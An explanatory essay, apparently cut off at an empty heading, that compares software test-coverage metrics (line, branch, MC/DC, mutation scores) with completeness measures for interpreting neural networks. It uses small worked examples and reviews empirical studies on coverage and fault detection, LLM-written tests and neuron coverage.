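# Measuring How Much of a Neural Network Is Understood, with Lessons from Software Test Coverage

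## What a coverage figure is and what it means to understand part of a network

Code coverage is the share of a program's parts, usually its lines, that run during testing. Software teams collect it automatically and often set a minimum. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, whereas ordinary testing only records what the outputs are. They now report numbers similar to code coverage, such as the share of a network, or of its behaviour, that they can explain. Any number of this kind is a completeness measure.

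Suppose an auditor from outside the development team must judge whether a model is fit for use, and receives a completeness measure of 95%. What can the auditor conclude from it? Engineers have argued for decades over the same question about code coverage, so their debate is a natural place to look for an answer. Two very small examples are enough to introduce the vocabulary of each field.

### A ten-line program

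The program below computes a train fare. Its specification is that each kilometre costs 2 coins, children under 12 pay half, passengers aged 65 and over get 3 coins off, and no ticket costs less than 1 coin.

```
1   def fare(km, age):
2       rate = 2
3       price = rate * km
4       if age < 12:
5           price = price / 2
6       if age > 65:
7           price = price - 3
8       if price < 1:
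9           price = 1
10      return price
```

Line 6 contains a fault, a defect that can produce wrong behaviour. It has "more than 65" instead of "65 or more", so a passenger of exactly 65 pays too much. In their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) distinguish a fault from a failure, which is a run of the program that gives a wrong output. The fault in line 6 causes a failure only when the program is run for a passenger of exactly 65.

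A test suite is a set of tests run together on a program. A suite for this program might have four tests, each with an expected result: an adult of 30 travelling 10 km (20 coins), a child of 8 travelling 10 km (10 coins), a passenger of 70 travelling 10 km (17 coins), and an adult of 30 travelling 0 km (1 coin). The first test alone runs six of the nine lines below the heading line, a coverage of 67%. Each of the others adds one line, bringing coverage to 100%. The suite also reaches 100% branch coverage, which measures how many of the possible outcomes of decisions the tests produce. The three "if" lines have two outcomes each, and the suite produces all six. All four tests pass even though the program still contains the fault.

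A test suite with 100% coverage keeps that figure even if someone deletes the expected results, so that the tests run the program but don't check its output. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) warn on Google's testing blog that coverage guarantees only that a test executed the lines, not that it tested them correctly. They recommend mutation testing as a better check. The tester makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change that serves as an artificial fault, and counts how many of them the suite detects.

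Here are four mutants of the fare program. One doubles the child's price where the original halves it, and the test with the child detects it. One adds 3 coins for older passengers where the original subtracts them, and the test with the 70-year-old detects that. A third changes "less than 1" in line 8 to "1 or less", which makes no difference to any fare, so testers leave it out of the count. The last changes "more than 65" in line 6 to "65 or more". No test detects it. The mutation score is therefore two out of three, or 67%, for a suite with perfect coverage. (The undetected mutant happens to be the correct program. A tester who writes a test for age 65 in order to catch it will find the real fault.)

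### A network with two neurons

A neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote its steps. It consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called parameters, and adds up the results, usually with a further step such as replacing a negative total with zero. The value a neuron takes on a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

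For example, a small network might score messages for spam. It has three inputs, one each for the words "prize", "invoice" and "lunch". Each input is 1 if the message contains its word and 0 if not. Neuron 1 adds the inputs for "prize" and "lunch". Neuron 2 adds those for "invoice" and "lunch". The score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. The network has eight parameters, six leading into the neurons (two of them zero) and two leading out.

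| Word in the message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Score with neuron 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| invoice | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| lunch | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the scores in the fourth column are the desired ones, and the loss is the average squared difference from them. The intact network has a loss of 0. The last column shows an ablation, in which a researcher replaces part of the network's activations with a reference value to see what changes. Setting neuron 2 to zero raises the loss to 0.67. Setting it to its average over the three messages, 2/3, raises the loss only to 0.22, so the increase depends on the reference value as well as on the neuron.

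Neuron 1 is active for both "prize" and "lunch", so the activations of both neurons are needed to tell which word occurred. Each word has its own pattern across the two neurons. Such a pattern is a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something the network represents. This network holds three features in two neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition. A message with both "prize" and "invoice" produces the activations 1 and 1, the same as a message with "lunch", so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

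A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo superposition. Researchers train it to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. For the spam network, a good dictionary would have three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Because training rewards using few entries, the autoencoder would write the activations of a "lunch" message as (1, 1) alone rather than as the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

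A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The circuit that raises the score for "prize" consists of one input, neuron 1, the output, and the two connections between them. Ablating neuron 2 does not change it.

### The form that the figures share

Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*, describe a coverage criterion as something that supplies a set of requirements and measures how many of them a suite satisfies. Completeness measures fit the same description, once it makes room for weights. Somebody has to choose a list of items (the denominator), a rule for counting an item as done (the numerator) and a weight for each item. If item i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 for an item that counts as done and 0 for one that does not, then

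score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Some measures give partial credit, and then cᵢ can lie anywhere in between.

Each choice changes the score. The test with the adult travelling 10 km runs 67% of the lines but produces only three of the six branch outcomes, or 50%. Lines can also be weighted by how many passengers cause them to run. If 15 of every 100 passengers are children, 20 are over 65 and 5 pay the minimum fare, six lines have weight 100 and the other three have weights 15, 20 and 5. The same test then covers 600/640 of the total weight, or 94%, and all three figures are correct. Similarly, someone who has explained only the "prize" circuit has explained one of the three features, or two of the eight parameters. Choosing the list is much harder in a network with billions of parameters.

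In teaching slides on testing, Pezzè and Young (2007) say the list can come from the code, a model of the system, or the faults that engineers expect. DevelopSense's *Talking About Coverage*, an essay from a software-testing consultancy, argues that coverage is always relative to some model of the product, and that a proportion means little until somebody can describe what 100% would be. Suppose the train company also sells dog tickets and the programmer forgot them. Line coverage of the fare program can still reach 100%, because the missing lines are not on the list. A dictionary of features has the same weakness. If the sparse autoencoder never learned the "lunch" entry, a researcher could explain every entry in the dictionary and know nothing about "lunch".

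### Exercised and explained

A test coverage tool records whether a line ran by putting a counter on the line and reading it afterwards. Zhu and colleagues note that this measurement does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. No comparable tool exists for recording whether part of a network is understood. The main difference between the two kinds of figure is that test coverage counts items that a suite exercised, while a completeness measure is supposed to count items that somebody explained, so it also needs a standard for a correct explanation.

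Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They divide the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Decomposition provides the denominator of a completeness measure. The numerator should count only parts whose descriptions have passed validation. Sharkey and colleagues criticise researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

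Some completeness measures don't use descriptions. Barez and colleagues propose behavioural coverage, which is the share of inputs on which an intervention on the identified components changes a performance metric by at least some threshold. If the metric is the spam score, the threshold is 0.5, and the intervention sets neuron 2 to zero, the score changes by at least 0.5 on two of the three messages, so behavioural coverage is 67%. A person can compute that figure without knowing what neuron 2 does. It shows where the neuron matters, and in that respect it is closer to a count of lines run than to a count of lines understood.

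*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation. It must be model-level, or about the network itself and not the software around it, such as the tools the network can call. It must be ontic, referring to things really present in the network. It must also be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of steps from input to output, and falsifiable, making predictions that an experiment could refute.

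These conditions rule out the following explanation of the spam network: "the network ignores the word 'lunch' and subtracts 'invoice' from 'prize'". This explanation gives the right score for every possible message, because the two contributions of "lunch" always cancel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call it behaviourally faithful, because its outputs agree with the network's. They reserve "explanatorily faithful" for an explanation whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. This one's do not, because "lunch" activates both neurons. Ablation also reveals the error. If the network ignored "lunch", setting neuron 2 to zero would leave the score of a "lunch" message at 0, but the score rises to +1. The difference could matter in practice, because further training that weakened neuron 2 would start to raise the spam scores of innocent messages about lunch.

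Whether an item meets the four conditions can be a matter of degree, because an explanation can be more or less faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can interpret a network only at a chosen scale and metric of precision, so someone has to choose a tolerance for counting items in the numerator. The conditions also don't always single out one explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that both appeared valid. If both teams had reported 100% completeness, at least one of the figures would have been worthless, and readers could not have told which from the figures alone.

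Explaining each part of a model can leave unexplained how the parts combine. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) applies the word "coverage" to explanation and distinguishes two kinds. Structural coverage requires a hypothesis about what each part of a model does, together with evidence for it. Compositional coverage requires the same for every way in which parts combine. The paper's example is a regression with 10,000 input variables, which multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results. Explaining each coefficient is trivial, so structural coverage is complete. But the only general account of the whole may be that 10,000 things add up, which would help hardly anyone understand a prediction. The spam network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Even with a correct description of both neurons, we can't work out how the network treats "lunch"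 unless we also know that the output subtracts one neuron from the other.

Merry and colleagues point out that a model can be fully explainable and wrong. For example, "Passengers over 65 get 3 coins off" accurately explains line 6 of the fare program, but the behaviour it describes is a fault. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the explanation with the specification.

### Finding gaps and certifying

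A programmer can use coverage to find lines that no test runs and write tests for them, and a manager can use the overall figure, say 87%, to decide whether to approve a release. Martin Fowler recommends the first use and rejects the second in *Test Coverage* (2012). He writes that coverage helps to find untested code but is "of little use as a numeric statement of how good your tests are".

Using coverage to find gaps needs little supporting evidence. If no test ran a line, no test has checked what that line does, so Arguelles and colleagues treat a low figure as a guarantee that large areas of the product are untested. Evidence is still needed on whether filling the gaps finds enough faults to justify the effort. Coverage can be used the same way for a network if the measure shows where the gaps are. A list of unexplained features gives a researcher somewhere to start, but knowing only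 that 10% of something is missing does not. The missing 10% may also be the part that matters, and Merry and colleagues caution against partial scores because it is hard to know beforehand which part of a model is most important to explain.

To certify that a program has been tested enough is to make a claim about faults that nobody has found. Zhu and colleagues open their survey with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They recount that in the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a criterion that only an error-free program could pass. Other researchers soon showed that no computable criterion meets Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements. Engineers instead use a threshold, and may stop testing once the score reaches it. In 1997 Zhu and colleagues judged that the exact relation between any such criterion and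 the reliability of the software was unclear.

A threshold therefore needs a different kind of evidence, drawn from many programs, that test suites with higher scores find more faults. Using a completeness measure as a certificate would likewise require evidence that people who can explain more of a network miss fewer of its faults. Turning the score into a requirement makes that evidence harder to get. Fowler observes that people will reach a coverage target if somebody sets one, and that they can easily do so with poor tests. The four fare tests would satisfy any coverage target even without their expected results. Similarly, a team told to explain 95% of a model's features could probably meet that requirement by writing vaguer descriptions.

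## Whether code coverage predicts fault detection

Software researchers have often studied whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults, and their results conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared (suites for one program, or whole projects) and what they counted as a fault. They also used several kinds of coverage, which are easiest to tell apart on a small example.

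### Statement, decision and modified condition/decision coverage

The train company from the fare example also refunds half the ticket price if it cancels the train or the train runs more than 60 minutes late.

```
1   def refund(price, minutes_late, cancelled):
2       amount = 0
3       if minutes_late > 60 or cancelled:
4           amount = price - 10
5       return amount
```

Statement coverage counts executable statements instead of lines. This program has four, in lines 2 to 5. Decision coverage is another name for branch coverage. The only decision here, in line 3, can be true or false and consists of two conditions, "more than 60 minutes late" and "cancelled". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires every decision and every condition to come out both ways, and requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Aviation regulators expect MC/DC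 for the most critical aircraft software.

Here are three tests, all for a ticket that cost 20 coins:

| Test | Minutes late | Cancelled | Decision in line 3 | Expected refund | Refund the program gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | no | true | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | no | false | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | yes | true | 10 | 10 |

Test A runs all four statements, so it alone gives 100% statement coverage. It gives only 50% decision coverage, because the decision comes out true but not false. Adding test B raises that to 100%. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the words "or cancelled", since neither involves a cancelled train. MC/DC exposes this kind of gap. A and B differ only in the delay, and the decision changes, so they show that the delay matters, but not that cancellation does. Test C shows that cancellation matters, because it differs from B only in the cancellation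 and the decision changes again. Together, the three tests reach 100% on every criterion.

All three tests pass even though the program is wrong. Line 4 should halve the price, but it subtracts 10 coins instead. Both calculations give the same answer for a 20-coin ticket, so tests A and C run the faulty line without revealing the fault. A test with a 40-coin ticket would reveal it, because the passenger would get 30 coins back instead of 20, but that test would not raise any of the three coverage figures. How often a test that runs a faulty line also reveals the fault is an empirical question.

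### Comparing test suites for one program

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, reviewed twelve earlier studies. Eight of them had found some link between coverage and fault detection that did not depend on the number of tests, but they disagreed about its strength, and most had used programs of under 6,000 lines. Inozemtseva and Holmes chose five much larger Java systems, from the date library Joda Time (about 80,000 lines) to the Closure Compiler (724,000 lines). Each system came with a suite that its developers had written. The researchers drew random subsets of it: 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on up to 3,000 tests where the system had that many. This gave them 31,000 suites. For each one they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage. (The last is a close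 relative of MC/DC. It requires four tests for a decision with two conditions, where MC/DC can manage with three.)

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants as the faults, between 9,552 and 50,302 for each system. That was too many to check by hand for mutants that behave exactly like the original program, so they left out every mutant that the developers' full suite missed. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents. Some of those probably did change the program's behavior in ways the developers' tests failed to detect, so the study's results may be less informative about faults that are hard to find.

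They scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the ordinary mutation score, and the normalised score counts only mutants in lines that the suite runs. No suite can detect a mutant in a line it never runs, so we should expect the raw score to rise with coverage even if high-coverage suites are no better at checking the lines they run. Suppose the mutants are spread evenly over the program. A suite that runs 50% of the lines and detects 80% of the mutants there has a raw score of 40%. A suite that runs 60% of the lines and detects 70% of the mutants there has a higher raw score, 42%, despite its lower normalised score.

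The correlations in the study are mostly Kendall's τ, which depends only on rank order. Take every pair of suites and see whether the one with higher coverage also detects more mutants. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs where it does minus the share where it doesn't. A τ of 0.80 means that coverage picks the better suite in 90% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that it does no better than a coin. These were the results for statement coverage when Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the number of tests:

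| System | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Most of these are high. The exception is HSQLDB, a database system, where suites with more coverage detected a smaller share of the mutants in the lines they ran, because their tests ran a lot of code without checking much of it.

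But a suite of 1,000 tests will usually both run more code and detect more mutants than a suite of 10. To remove this effect, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests. For Joda Time, the correlation fell from 0.80–0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size, so the suite with higher coverage still had the higher raw score in at least 73% of pairs. Across the five systems, the correlations at fixed size were typically low for the normalised score and moderate for the raw score.

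Stricter criteria added little, since the three kinds of coverage ranked the suites in nearly the same order, with τ above 0.9 between any two of them. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude, as Fowler does, that coverage helps to find undertested code but makes a poor target. They acknowledge that some earlier studies had found that fault detection improved only at very high coverage, which randomly drawn suites rarely reached.

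### Comparing projects

Developers usually have one test suite and want to know whether it is good enough. In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) argued that this calls for a comparison across projects. They began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of those would not build or took too long to run, which left about 230 for which they could compare the statement coverage of the project's own suite with its mutation score.

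The mutation score was roughly 0.87 times the statement coverage, so a project with 60% coverage should detect about 52% of mutants. Statement coverage predicted mutation scores well, accounting for 94% of their variation (R² = 0.94). Decision coverage was slightly less predictive (R² = 0.92), and path coverage, which counts routes through the code, was much less so (R² = 0.75). For test suites that the automatic tool Randoop generated, the R² for statement coverage was 0.72.

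The R² of 0.94 probably overstates how well the line fits. Gopinath and colleagues forced their line through zero, which is reasonable because a suite with no coverage detects nothing. But statistical software normally measures R² for such a line against zero instead of against the average, which raises it. Kendall's τ does not have this problem, and it was still 0.82 for the developers' suites and 0.54 for the generated ones.

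A strong relationship between statement coverage and mutation score is also unsurprising. Gopinath and colleagues point out that if every statement yields the same number of mutants, and a suite detects every mutant in the statements it runs, its mutation score equals its statement coverage. Real suites miss some of those mutants, but the relationship will still be clear in a comparison that includes projects with almost no coverage and projects with almost complete coverage.

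An auditor is more likely to see projects with high coverage. Gopinath and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 41 projects whose own suites had at least 80% statement coverage. The R² stayed at 0.95, but τ fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Coverage picked the suite with the higher mutation score in about 73% of pairs among these projects, compared with 91% among all projects. It was much better at distinguishing weak test suites from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

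### The dispute over suite size

The two 2014 papers also seem to disagree about the effect of the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the number of tests explained much of the apparent effect of coverage. Gopinath and colleagues found that project size, which rises and falls with the size of the test suite, added nothing to the prediction once they accounted for coverage. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who include one author from each 2014 paper, tried to resolve the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*.

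They object to fixing the number of tests. Developers don't set out to write 30 tests, and a "test" is not a standard unit, since one may check a single calculation while another runs half the program. Developers who want to catch a fault are as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. Drawing 30 tests at random from a pool therefore doesn't resemble what developers or most automatic test generators do.

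Fixing suite size can also hide a real effect of coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated size as a confounder, something that raises both coverage and fault detection and so creates a misleading link between them. But a suite can also grow because a developer is trying to raise coverage. Suppose a developer notices that no test runs line 4 of the refund program, and writes one. Coverage rises, and the suite may now detect a fault in line 4. In the extreme case where every test covers exactly one new line, all suites of equal size have equal coverage, so coverage can't correlate with fault detection among them. Chen and colleagues argue that when size and coverage move together this closely, there is no good answer to which one "explains" fault detection, and that a fall in correlation after fixing size can't show which one is the cause.

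Their statistical objection concerns studies of real faults. For a single fault, each suite either detects it or doesn't. Coverage can take many values and the outcome only two, so even a perfect relationship can't produce a correlation of 1. If p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and coverage follows a normal distribution, the highest possible Pearson correlation (the ordinary kind, which measures fit to a straight line) is

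r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1−p))

where z is the value that a share p of a standard normal distribution exceeds. When half the suites detect the fault, z is 0 and the maximum is about 0.80. When 10% detect it, z is 1.28 and the maximum is 0.58. The same maximum applies when 90% detect it. A researcher who takes anything below 0.7 as less than strong would misjudge a perfect relationship.

Fixing the suite size makes this worse, because it often produces suites that nearly all detect the fault or nearly all miss it. In one example from Chen and colleagues, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool reveal a real fault in the Closure Compiler. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56. The correlation they observed at that size, between mutation score and fault detection, was 0.31, which is more than half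 of the maximum. For 15% of the 231 real faults they examined, the maximum at that suite size was below 0.1.

For one fault in another Java library, with a single revealing test in the pool, fixing the suite size strengthened the correlation. It was between 0.57 and 0.70 at fixed sizes and 0.39 when the size varied. If size were a confounder, fixing it should always weaken the correlation.

This argument most weakens a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which fixed suite size and correlated mutation scores with real faults. It weakens Inozemtseva and Holmes's study less, because they measured effectiveness as a share of thousands of mutants rather than as a yes-or-no outcome. The ceiling therefore can't explain the collapse in Joda Time, but the objection to fixing suite size still applies to their study.

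Chen and colleagues then tried a more realistic comparison. For each of the 231 faults, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new, stopping when no remaining test could raise coverage. They repeated this 100 times for each fault. At every step, they compared the chance that the kept tests had detected the fault with the chance for the same number of tests picked at random. On average, the tests chosen for coverage did better. They also did at least as well as tests chosen to detect new mutants, up to the point where coverage could rise no further.

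However, tests soon stop adding coverage. In the refund program, this happens after at most three tests, before anybody has tried a 40-coin ticket. Mutants can still guide the choice of tests after that point, and the most effective strategy was to use coverage first and then mutants. Chen and colleagues also started with suites that detected a fault and removed tests without reducing coverage. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault.

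Coverage is useful for choosing which test to add next, but it doesn't reliably predict what a fully covered suite will find. Studies of completeness measures for neural networks will also have to account for effort, because people who have explained more of a network have usually spent longer on it and might find more faults for that reason alone. A fair comparison would give two groups the same number of hours and have one choose its next component from the unexplained part of the network while the other chooses at random.

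### Faults that turned up later

Mutants are artificial, and collections of known faults contain only those that somebody has recorded carefully. In *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016) instead used faults that developers fixed later. They recorded which statements, blocks and methods the tests covered in 49 Java projects as of 1 December 2014, then counted the later changes that fixed a fault in each statement, block or method.

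The correlation between coverage and later fixes was weak, with τ between −0.13 and −0.21. Simply dividing code into covered and uncovered was more useful. Covered statements needed 0.68 fixes on average, compared with 1.20 for uncovered statements. Covered methods needed 0.40 fixes per line, compared with 0.87 for uncovered methods.

This design largely avoids the dispute over suite size. A large suite may find more faults overall, but its size alone wouldn't explain why covered statements have fewer faults than uncovered statements in the same program. However, developers might write code more carefully in the places they test, which would produce the same difference. The data are also noisy, because the software that identified fixes recognised only 43% of those in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. For whole classes, which are larger units of code, the pattern reversed, and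 fully covered classes needed more fixes than the rest.

*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study in which Kochhar and colleagues examined 100 open-source Java projects. They found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of faults discovered after release, even after allowing for the project's length or complexity.

This is compatible with the strong result of Gopinath and colleagues, because the number of faults left in a program depends on how many it started with. A suite that detects 90% of the faults in a program with 100 leaves ten, while one that detects 50% in a program with four leaves two. Projects also differ in how many people use them and report problems. An auditor usually wants to know what is left, and even a perfect measure of a suite's ability to detect faults would not be enough to tell them.

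### Tests written by language models

Language models now write many tests, usually by reading the code under test. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined how this affects the value of coverage. They selected 318 Java methods, each with a known fault and a corrected version. Eleven language models wrote a total of 101,123 tests for the faulty and corrected versions. Two of the models were used both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

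When the models worked from the corrected code, those with higher coverage tended to write better tests. Across the 13 settings, average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of faults detected, and the correlation was the same when Zhao and colleagues kept exactly ten tests in every suite. The correlation for statement coverage was 0.62. Thirteen settings is a small sample, but the result for branch coverage is unlikely to be due to chance. Among different collections of suites by the same model, the correlations were typically below 0.2, so coverage could help someone choose a model but not choose among that model's suites.

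The number of tests mattered little, unlike in the 2014 study of random subsets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model writes roughly as many tests as a method needs, so a longer suite mostly reflects a more complicated method. They also found that the kinds of coverage were less interchangeable than Inozemtseva and Holmes had reported.

When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection across models, within each model and in the pooled data. One of the faults shows why. The method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if the program stores them differently, but the faulty version reports that "abc" differs from an "abc" stored in another form. A language model wrote a test that checks that the two are equal when it was given the corrected version, but a test that checks that they differ when it was given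 the faulty one. The second test runs the faulty line and adds to coverage, but it passes, and would fail only if somebody fixed the fault.

A test can detect a fault by comparing the program's output with an expected result. If whoever writes the test takes the expected result from the program itself, the test will pass even if the program is wrong, and running more of the code will not help much. However, the models sometimes inferred the intended behaviour from names and context. They all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do this more often.

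Newer models have made coverage less informative in another way, because nearly all of their tests reach the top of the scale. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, combined ten model configurations with four prompts and asked for tests of 100 Python classes. Median line coverage was 100% in all 40 combinations. Average mutation scores ranged from 84% to 96%, so the suites did differ, but line coverage could not rank them. (These figures include only suites that ran properly. In some combinations that was fewer than 20 of the 100.)

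A faulty program may also lack code that it needs, like the fare program without dog tickets. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. The faulty version leaves out the special case. A test with n greater than m reveals the fault but runs no statements that an ordinary test misses, so a tester who wanted only to raise coverage would discard it.

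Tambon and colleagues measure how much of the written request for a program the tests cover, instead of how much of its code. They split the request into requirements and use a language model to judge which requirements each test addresses. In two collections of programming problems, tests chosen to cover the requirements revealed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests chosen to cover the code. The requirements were a much better guide than the code even though the language model can misjudge which ones a test covers.

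### Explaining a model that may be faulty

A researcher explaining a neural network is in much the same position as a language model reading code that may be faulty. The researcher takes both the components to explain and the standard for a correct explanation from the network itself, so accurately explaining harmful behaviour raises the completeness measure as much as accurately explaining anything else.

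The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers could validate a completeness measure in a misleading way. Suppose they show that higher completeness goes with better detection of later damage, using networks that worked correctly when they were explained. This would support using the measure to monitor a trusted network for changes, but not to audit a network that may have been faulty from the start, because coverage lost its predictive value when programs were already faulty. This is an argument by analogy, since the coverage studies concern ordinary programs, but anyone who offers completeness as evidence in an audit ought to show that it works on networks that were already faulty.

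A neural network can also have a fault like the missing special case. Suppose a model should refuse a certain kind of request but never learned to. No component carries out the refusal, so researchers could explain every component without noticing that the refusal is missing. To notice, they would have to start from a list of what the model ought to do and look for each item in the network.

Explanations can reveal faults that tests miss. A test reveals the fault in the refund program only if the chosen ticket does not cost 20 coins. A person who reads "line 4 takes 10 coins off the price" and knows that passengers should get half back can see the fault without choosing a ticket. Faults might therefore be easier to find in an explained component than in a covered line. But the reader has to know what the component should do, and nobody has written that down for most of what a large network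 computes.

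## Neuron coverage, the direct transfer of code coverage to neural networks

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network performs the same calculations on every input and only the numbers differ. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *DeepXplore* on fifteen networks, built for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and steering a car. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of the Python code behind each network. The researchers proposed counting neurons instead of lines, and others have since published many variations. Neuron coverage counts the neurons that tests activate, whether or not anyone has explained them, so it is not a completeness measure. But it is the closest thing to code coverage that a network can have, and researchers have checked whether it correlates with finding errors.

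### Counting activated neurons

A test suite covers a neuron if at least one test pushes the neuron's activation above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

(Pei and colleagues' formula counts a neuron as covered only if its activation is above t on every test, but their text makes clear that one test is enough.) Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before. Activations can be much larger in some layers than in others, so testers often rescale them within each layer to run from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3% and 33% of the neurons, depending on the network.

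*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, five in a middle layer and one output neuron. For one input, four of the six have activations above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 67%. Only one has an activation above 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17%.

The threshold matters just as much in real networks, so an auditor learns very little from a neuron coverage figure reported without it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran the same test images through a 21-layer and a 54-layer version of the image classifier ResNet. At a threshold of 0.3, coverage was above 99.9% for both. At 0.9, it was 43% for the shallower network and 20% for the deeper one.

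Low thresholds are also easy to satisfy. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that 800 images of a single digit covered every neuron of a digit classifier at a threshold of 0. The spam network from the first section needs only one test to reach full coverage, because a "lunch" message activates both neurons. If training had wrongly left the connection from "invoice" to neuron 2 at zero, an "invoice" message would score 0 instead of −1, but the "lunch" test would still pass with 100% neuron coverage.

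Pei and colleagues believed that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so activating more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. In one digit classifier, each image activated roughly 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had only 46. Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular function.

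They then built a tool that uses coverage to search for errors. It takes several networks trained for the same job and alters an input until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The tool treats disagreement as a sign of an error, so nobody has to specify the correct output for each test. It found thousands of errors. In one case, the tool slightly darkened a road photograph and a network steered into a guardrail.

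It is less clear how much the coverage goal contributed. In three runs on digit images, adding it raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade, because the altered images were more varied and many disagreements have the same cause. But they measured variety by how much the pixel values differed from the original image, and did not count separate faults.

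### Finer versions of the measure

Later criteria divide a neuron's behaviour more finely. Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and three tests produce activations of 1, 3 and 12.

- **k-multisection coverage** splits the training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With k = 5, the tests reach the sections 0–2 and 2–4, which is 40%.
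- **Boundary coverage** counts the two regions outside the training range. The activation of 12 reaches the upper region and no test reaches the lower one, which is 50%.
- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- **Surprise coverage** measures how far a test's whole pattern of activations lies from the patterns in the training data. It divides that distance into intervals, up to a chosen maximum, and counts the intervals that the tests reach.

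These criteria are harder to satisfy with a handful of tests, but the measured coverage still depends on parameters that someone has to choose. Li and colleagues found that, for the same test images, the k-multisection coverage of one small digit classifier was 95% with k = 10 and 35% with k = 10,000.

### Neuron coverage and adversarial examples

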